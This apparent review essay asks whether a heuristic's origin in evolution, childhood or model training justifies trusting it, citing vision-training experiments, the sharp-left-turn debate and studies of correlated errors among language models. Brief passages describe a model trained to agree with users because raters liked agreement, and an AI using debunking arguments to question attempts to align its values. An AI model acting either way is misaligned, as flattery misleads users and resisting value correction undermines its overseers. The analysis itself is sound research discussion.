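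Meeting the condition implies less about error rates than it seems to. The animal that flees from all but the faintest rustles meets it, because it benefits from the few alarms that are true. Wilkins and Griffiths say that an organism tracks truth optimally if it gets as much relevant truth as its resources allow and tolerates no more error than that requires. A rule whose alarms are 95% false can satisfy this definition. Their principle also concerns beliefs that it is reasonable to "accept and act on", but an alarm can make it reasonable to act without accepting the belief. When the probability of a predator is 5%, it is reasonable to flee but not to believe that a predator is there.

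The condition is more useful for spotting heuristics whose success doesn't depend on whether the beliefs they produce are true. Wilkins and Griffiths mention people's unrealistically positive views of themselves, which McKay and Dennett consider the most plausible case of selection for false belief. If such optimism helps because it keeps people trying, it would help just as much when it is unfounded.

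Kyriacou, in *Evolutionary Debunking*, objects that the condition fails its own test, since believing in it can hardly have helped anyone's ancestors survive. Wilkins and Griffiths could defend the condition indirectly, as they defend science. Kyriacou also points out that their argument relies on norms, such as proportioning belief to evidence, whose truth evolution does not obviously explain either. Kyriacou adds that "common sense" is a vague category. Moral and religious beliefs are common in every culture, so it is unclear why they don't count as common sense.

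Launonen and Visala also object, drawing on earlier work by Jonathan Jong and Visala, that the cause of a belief differs from the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé is said to have thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Dreams are not a reliable way to learn chemistry, but experiments later confirmed the structure. Likewise, a heuristic's origin matters most when there is no better evidence of its reliability, and it should count for little once someone has measured the heuristic's error rate.

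### What childhood adds

Human heuristics are shaped by evolution and by the years each person spends acting on the world and seeing what happens. A toddler who mistakes a picture of a cup for a real one discovers the mistake when reaching for it. A child who carries a real cup around sees it from many sides and against many backgrounds, so cues that might always appear together in a collection of photographs also appear apart.

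Evolution and childhood support some heuristics far more than others. Mistakes about grasping, falling and distance usually show up within seconds, but someone who judges strangers' honesty by their faces may never find out which judgements were wrong.

Beliefs formed from feedback can also persist after people learn that the feedback was false. In an experiment that Stich describes, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and researchers told them they were doing well, about average or badly, regardless of their answers. The researchers then explained that the feedback was false and showed each person the instruction sheet that had assigned them to a group. People who had been told they were doing well still rated their ability more highly than the others did.

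The senses also develop in a fixed order. Newborns' vision is blurred, with little colour and weak contrast, and it sharpens over months and years. Several researchers think the early blur helps, because a child who can't see fine detail has to learn from the overall form of things. Children born with cataracts can have lasting trouble recognising how the parts of a face fit together, even after the cataracts are removed. But these children also went without normal sight for a time, so we can't tell how much of the trouble comes from the change in order. Researchers can test the effect of order more cleanly in neural networks, by training them on the same images in different orders.

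### Training a network on an infant's view

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to alter training images. The images were blurred, nearly grey and missing their fainter patterns early in training, and became clearer as training went on. All tests used the original sharp images.

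The main experiment trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. On pictures like the cat with elephant skin, reliance on shape is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. Adults score about 0.96.

With standard training, the network scored 0.34 for reliance on shape and classified 62.99% of ordinary pictures correctly. When the images matured by four months of development per pass through the data, reliance on shape rose to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.03%. At two months per pass, reliance was 0.83, but accuracy was 4.3 points lower than with standard training. At one month per pass, reliance reached 0.90. These settings also differed in how strongly they reduced contrast. In a wider search on a smaller dataset, the researchers found a trade-off between reliance on shape and accuracy.

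Blurred and faded images might have this effect in any order, just by adding variety. To test this, Lu and colleagues kept the same levels of blur, contrast and colour but shuffled their order. After the first 20 months of simulated development, the network trained in the natural order relied consistently more on shape than the shuffled one, on average over three training runs. The order therefore had an effect beyond that of the mix of images.

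Most of the effect came from contrast, although earlier work had concentrated on blur. The researchers trained networks with different combinations of the three changes, once each:

| What developed during training | Reliance on shape |
|---|---|
| Nothing (standard training) | 0.34 |
| Sharpness only | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast only | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Blurring removes fine patterns from an image, while reducing contrast removes weak ones, whether fine or coarse. Lu and colleagues suggest that weak patterns mostly carry texture and strong ones carry the structure of the object. Gentler versions of their contrast filter gave similar results, but they warn that the filter is a simplification and its images are not a copy of what infants see. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what reduced contrast does to a network than about why children rely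 on shape.

The researchers also tested the networks on scenes whose parts form a hidden shape, such as a cat made of city buildings, because a high score on pictures with conflicting cues may not mean that a network recognises whole shapes. A standard network named the hidden shape in 8.71% of these pictures, and the network with the slowest development did so in 36.21%. Another network, trained on pictures with altered textures, named it in 14.32%, although such networks score well when cues conflict. Staged training also gave about twice the accuracy of standard training on images with high levels of noise, blur or bad weather.

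### Video from a child's head camera

*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea on about 35,000 frames from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 32 months. Four kinds of network learned from the frames without labels, partly by treating neighbouring frames as views of the same thing. For the first 30% of training, the images went from blurred to sharp and from grey to coloured. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to each network's output. The table shows reliance on shape as a percentage.

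| Learning method and network | Natural order | Shuffled order | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, vision transformer | 29.1 | 21.1 | 19.8 |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 45.1 | 34.2 | 41.1 |
| DINO, vision transformer | 19.2 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| DINO, ResNet | 24.0 | 21.7 | 19.3 |

The natural order beat the shuffled order in all four cases, which agrees with Lu and colleagues. But the gain over standard training was much smaller, and in one case only 0.1 points. The test covered just three categories of object, and several of the differences could be chance variation between runs. The scores can't be compared directly with those on ecoset, because Cai and colleagues calculated them differently. They also left out the development of contrast, which may be one reason their gains were small.

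Early limits on vision seem to help partly because of their timing. In a separate experiment with videos of single objects, Cai and colleagues reversed the natural order, training a network first on full colour and last on nearly grey images. On damaged pictures, this network made more errors than one trained only on full colour, while a network trained in the natural order, from nearly grey to full colour, made the fewest.

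Both studies show that the order of experience can change which cue a network uses by default. Whether the new default is more reliable depends on the pictures. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, reliance on shape rose at every setting, but accuracy on ordinary photographs rose at one setting and fell at another. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, the network that relied most on shape recognised 41.1% of black silhouettes, compared with 54.4% for its standard counterpart. A stronger preference for shape could well make a network less accurate on tissue scans and textiles, where the answer depends on fine texture. The human preference for shape developed among cups, chairs and animals, and professionals who read tissue scans need years of training to overcome it.

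## What a training origin vouches for in a model

Developers can select for correct answers much more directly than natural selection selects for true beliefs, and they can record the whole training process. But training may never include the conditions in which people later use the model. Whether the model's heuristics deserve more or less trust than human ones depends on which of these facts matters more in a given case.

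### Three origins compared

| | Evolution | A person's own learning | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns a reward | Surviving and leaving offspring | Food, comfort, approval, correct predictions | A low loss on the data or a high score from a grader |
| Environment | The places where the ancestors lived | The places where the person lives | Whatever the developers collected or simulated |
| Consequence of an error | Sometimes death | Pain, embarrassment, correction or nothing | A small change to the parameters |
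| Match with the place of use | Good for old problems, often poor for new ones | Usually close, because people mostly learn where they live | As close as the developers made it |
| Inspection and reruns | Fossils, genes and comparisons between species, but no rerun | Observation and some experiments, but no rerun | Data, saved copies and logs, with reruns possible |

Natural selection can keep a rule that is usually wrong, such as fleeing from faint rustles, while a developer can score every answer for correctness. In some fields an automatic checker can do this perfectly. Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, gives the examples of chess, which the program AlphaZero learned with a simulator that detects checkmate, and formal proofs, which the program Lean checks. A heuristic that has helped a model pass millions of such checks has a better track record than one that only had to let our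 ancestors survive. Byrnes notes that no such checker exists for macroeconomics, law or moral philosophy.

The record of training also helps. If a developer suspects that a bird classifier relies on water because nearly all the waterbirds in its training pictures were on water, the developer can change the pictures and retrain it. Nobody can do the same for the human fear of snakes, because that would require rerunning evolution without snakes. Outside assessors may get little benefit from this option, though, because they often have neither the training data nor the saved copies of the model.

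One reason to doubt what a model learns in training is that training rewards outputs that match the data or score well with graders, even when the data or graders are wrong. Training also usually weights errors by how common they are. If one training example in 100,000 shows a certain kind of emergency, getting it wrong adds almost nothing to the average loss, even if the same mistake would kill someone once the model is in use. Natural selection penalizes fatal mistakes more heavily, since an animal that dies young loses all its future offspring. Developers can give emergencies more weight, but only if they know which ones to include.

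A model may also never get feedback on the results of its advice. A person who walks to the car wash discovers the mistake on arrival, because the car is still at home. A language model that recommends walking can't learn from that mistake unless someone includes it in the training data.

### Brains and networks as blind fits

One view from neuroscience is that evolution, brains and artificial networks all work by blind fitting, which makes the three origins look more alike. On this view, each adjusts many parts until the result suits its surroundings, without working out the rules behind those surroundings.

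A network trained on points from a regular wave between −5 and 5 can predict new points in that range very well, but its predictions go wrong at 10 because it hasn't learned the formula for the wave. Similarly, people are best at recognising faces like the ones they grew up seeing.

If this view is right, experience supports a heuristic to the extent that it covered the relevant cases densely and widely, whether it came from a childhood or a dataset. A large enough training set could then support a heuristic at least as well as a childhood does.

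Deciding what counts as coverage is difficult. A million photographs of ducks on water cover ducks densely but provide no information about ducks on grass. A child sees varied examples in everyday life without anyone planning it, while a developer has to notice that the photographs lack this variety. People can also sometimes reason beyond their experience, as when someone who knows the formula for a wave calculates its value at a point they have never observed.

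### Whether training is more like evolution or a lifetime

In a separate debate about advanced AI, researchers disagree about which human process training resembles. Some expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not. They often compare this to human evolution. Selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people invented contraception once they were able to.

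*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that evolution is a bad analogy for training, and that a person's own learning is a closer one. Animals go through billions of steps of learning in their lifetimes, but what they learn is lost when they die. Selection only shifts the balance of traits in the next generation. It shapes how animals learn and what they find rewarding, and each animal then forms its own habits. Gradient descent changes the network that produces the behaviour, much as a person's learning changes the brain. Human learning also provides more evidence, because researchers can study billions of human lives, but the species evolved only once.

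Pope defended this in an exchange about Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, using the example of an imaginary car maker that fits landmines as hubcaps. Other makers can learn nothing from what happens to its cars if their own decisions have quite different causes.

Critics reply that Pope overstates how much each generation loses, since many young animals learn by copying their parents. Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a loose analogy, but still expects surprises. He imagines Ev, a demigod who designed humans 100,000 years ago. Ev gives them a learning algorithm and some innate drives, such as a liking for sweet food, and checks that these lead to sensible behaviour in Africa at that time. When Ev returns in 2025, people are eating ice cream and taking drugs to suppress their hunger. Ev chose and tested the drives deliberately, but could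 not foresee what people would do once they had changed their surroundings.

This reply applies to heuristics as well as goals, because AI can change the conditions that made a heuristic work. For example, a model that screens job applications might treat fluent writing as a sign of effort. Fluency was a fair cue when it took effort, but it becomes a poor one once applicants can have a language model write their letters.

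*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding than raw natural selection. A breeder, like a developer, has a purpose and can change course, but can select only for traits that appear in the animals at hand. A commenter on *The evolution argument sucks* also prefers the comparison with a person's learning, but considers experiments on language models more relevant than any analogy. This seems right for judging heuristics, since a developer can use tests to answer most of the questions that the analogies are meant to answer.

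### Networks with an evolved starting point

A baby's brain is already the product of a long evolution, while a network usually starts with random parameters. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, tested what difference an evolved start makes. They repeated three steps over thousands of generations:

1. Train each network in the generation briefly by gradient descent.
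2. Score the trained networks on the task.
3. Take the parameters that the best networks had before training, add small random changes, and use the results as the next generation.

The third step discards everything the networks learned, so selection favours starting points that learn well, whether or not they can already do the task.

In one task, a network had to balance a pole on a moving platform for up to 1,000 time steps. Networks trained by ordinary gradient descent lasted all 1,000, as did networks produced by an ordinary genetic algorithm, which selects for performance without any training. After 2,000 generations, the evolved starting point kept the pole up for an average of 5.3 steps, no better than an untrained network. Yet it pushed in the same direction as the successful networks more often than chance would explain.

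In the other task, networks learned the attributes of various plants and animals. The evolved starting points had no lower loss after 4,000 generations, but they became much quicker to train. The last one needed 148 passes through the data to reach a set standard, compared with 1,597 for an unevolved network. The evolved networks also no longer followed the usual order of learning, in which networks separate plants from animals before they separate birds from fish.

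Evolution therefore changed how fast the networks learned and in what order, but did not give them the skill itself. The experiment did not measure whether the resulting heuristics were more reliable. The networks were small, and the researchers evolved each one for the task it later learned. An evolved start could plausibly protect a network from some shortcuts by making a core feature more available. It could just as easily make a shortcut more available if that shortcut had worked throughout the network's evolution.

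### Whether a trained heuristic has a function

Some philosophers think that a history of selection can justify trust in a trait because it gives the trait a function. On Ruth Millikan's account, the function of a heart is to pump blood because pumping explains why hearts continued to be passed on. Peter Graham applies this idea to knowledge, arguing that people are entitled to their perceptual beliefs if their perceptual system has the function of reliably producing true beliefs and is working normally.

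Gradient descent strengthens whatever lowered the loss, so a heuristic's effect on the loss helps explain why the network still has it. This may not count as selection, since gradient descent adjusts one network and doesn't choose among rivals that reproduce. Reward training is closer to selection, because the model produces various answers and the optimiser strengthens whatever led to the better-scoring ones. If a thing has a function whenever its effects explain why it persists, then trained heuristics can have functions.

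A heuristic's origin in training helps to justify trusting it only if it persisted because its answers were right. The Waterbirds heuristic of classifying birds by their background passes this test, since it lowered the loss by giving right labels. It even satisfies Wilkins and Griffiths's condition that truth must explain success. A habit of agreeing with users fails the first test if it persisted because raters enjoyed agreement, since its function would then be to please.

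Having a function doesn't guarantee a low error rate. Millikan's example is sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg, though very few do. Functions also depend on the conditions in which selection took place. At the reserve where ducks rest on grass, the background heuristic works as it did in training but is often wrong. Graham accepts that a person with normal eyesight in very abnormal surroundings can be entitled to a false belief. That may be a fair judgement of the person, but a warden who uses a classifier still needs to know how many birds it misidentifies.

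A network's responses to some inputs have no history of selection in training. If training included no pixelated pictures, for example, it did not select how the network responds to them, which may be why copies trained with different seeds respond to them differently.

### When an origin counts against a heuristic

An origin can also be a reason for distrust. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss arguments that use the origin of human values against them. They begin with an example based on one by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. An evolutionary debunking argument works the same way:

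1. Natural selection shaped our values.
2. Natural selection does not track the truth about what is right.
3. Our values are therefore unjustified.

Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments "extremely controversial". Two of the three steps carry over to heuristics, at least in part.

The first step, showing what caused a heuristic, is often easier with a model than with people, because a developer can remove the suspected cause, train the model again and see whether the heuristic disappears.

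Whether training tracks the truth depends on the heuristic. If raters rewarded a model for agreeing, its statement that the user is right resembles the belief from the pill, because training would have produced it whether or not the user was right. But training strengthened an arithmetic heuristic learned from correct sums because it gave correct results. The background heuristic falls between the two, because training tracked the truth about the birds in the old photographs, but the connection is weaker at a new site.

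The conclusion about values carries over least well to heuristics. Anyone who checks a value has to rely on other values, which natural selection may also have shaped, but a warden can check a heuristic about birds by counting the birds at the lake, whatever the heuristic's origin.

Dale and Saad also consider AIs that apply debunking arguments to themselves. Such an AI would know that people helped choose its values, and that people are products of natural selection who often influence others for reasons unrelated to truth. It might then question any attempt to align it with human values. Because a wrong change of values in a powerful AI could be catastrophic, Dale and Saad would rather have AIs revise their values too little than too much. This caution is much less necessary for a bird classifier, because its developer can easily restore an earlier copy.

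### Human heuristics learned from text

A language model can learn human heuristics from what people write. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that current AIs learn to imitate human text and solve synthetic challenges, and don't face the mix of cooperation and competition that hunter-gatherers did. The page is about love and friendship, but heuristics can also depend on the circumstances in which people acquired them.

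A copied heuristic has some evidence behind it. Written advice on moving a sofa, for example, reflects the experience of many people who have moved one, and a model can pass it on even though it has no body. The heuristic is less reliable for a model when it worked because of something about the people who used it.

The recognition heuristic, which judges a city you recognize to be larger than one you don't, works only because people haven't heard of many cities. Both Pisa and Zhengzhou probably appear in a large language model's training text, so the rule can't decide between them. The model might instead go by how often the text mentions each city, but English text may well mention Pisa more than its population would suggest because of its famous tower.

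Other heuristics reflect the harm that a mistake would do to a person. People who write about wild mushrooms warn readers not to eat any they can't identify. A model that repeats this warning gives foragers excellent advice, because a mistake could poison them. But if a biologist uses the same model to sort photographs for a survey, and it answers "poisonous" whenever it is unsure, the survey will count far too many mushrooms as poisonous. An assessor could test for this by asking the model about the same photographs twice, once for advice on eating the mushroom and once for the probability that it is poisonous. The model should be cautious in its advice, but still give probabilities that match how often such mushrooms are poisonous.

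### Agreement between models with similar origins

When someone can't check an answer, they may ask several models and trust the answer if the models all agree. This helps less when the models make the same mistakes. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of cases. If they all fail on the same questions, all three are wrong in 10% of cases, and the second and third models add nothing.

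Real models fall between these extremes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to four-option questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model that grades other models tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, so it overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

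Some of this overlap comes from the questions. Many models will choose the same tempting wrong option, and if the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked down. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied this overlap in rough numerical estimates. On one set of questions, the models' errors correlated at 0.83, or 0.69 after the researchers removed a trend related to the size of the number. Similar training text, the questions and mistakes in the key could all have caused this. An audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possible mistakes in the key, but removing them changed the average error only slightly, so the key was not the main cause.

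For two models, the effect of correlation is easy to calculate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the rate at which both accept a false claim:

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' rates of accepting false claims, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured this correlation for 15 models, partly by training probes to read a verdict from each model's activations. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If two models each accept 10% of false claims, they would both accept 4.2% of them at the first correlation and 3.3% at the second, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. In the actual data, using different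 families lowered this joint rate from 9.8% to 8.9% with the same kind of probe and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The models' accuracy can easily matter more than whether they come from different companies.

Some errors that two models share can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false. In their example, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they both accept the true claim as well. The check catches those six but misses the other four, in which at least one model accepts only the false claim and so doesn't contradict itself.

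### Panels of models

Two panels of models can have the same correlations between pairs but differ in how often every model is wrong on the same question. Suppose each of three models is wrong on 10 of 100 questions, and each pair shares three of those errors. If every pair shares the same three, all three models fail together on 3% of the questions. If each pair shares a different three, all three models never fail together.

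Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers failed on the same problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, so no vote among them could have answered those 17 correctly. That is a rate of 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

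A majority vote among models can also lose right answers that some of them gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the problem as a number of independent votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*,

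effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Nine models from seven families judged how the sentences in 1,000 pairs were related, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine together were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Many of the pairs were ambiguous, but even on those where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

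People seem to be more independent than models. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of task, though the estimate comes from pooled answers, not fixed panels. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models on 568 questions. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. The human and model forecasters answered different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. One plausible reason is that models learn from much of the same text, while people share an evolutionary history but grow up separately.

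Shared errors are a problem for a safety proposal by Dale and Saad. They suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AIs that can act only when most or all members agree, in the hope that they will fall for different bad arguments. In a simple version, developers would fine-tune three copies of GPT-4 to have different moral outlooks. Copies of one model are unlikely to have very independent errors, since cross-tuning experiments found that biases depend more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data. Dale and Saad also suggest using different architectures and training data, which should help more. The measurements above concern questions with known answers, so they don't show how often such a parliament would agree on a bad action. Developers could test this by giving each member the same misleading arguments separately and counting how often all of them accept the same one.
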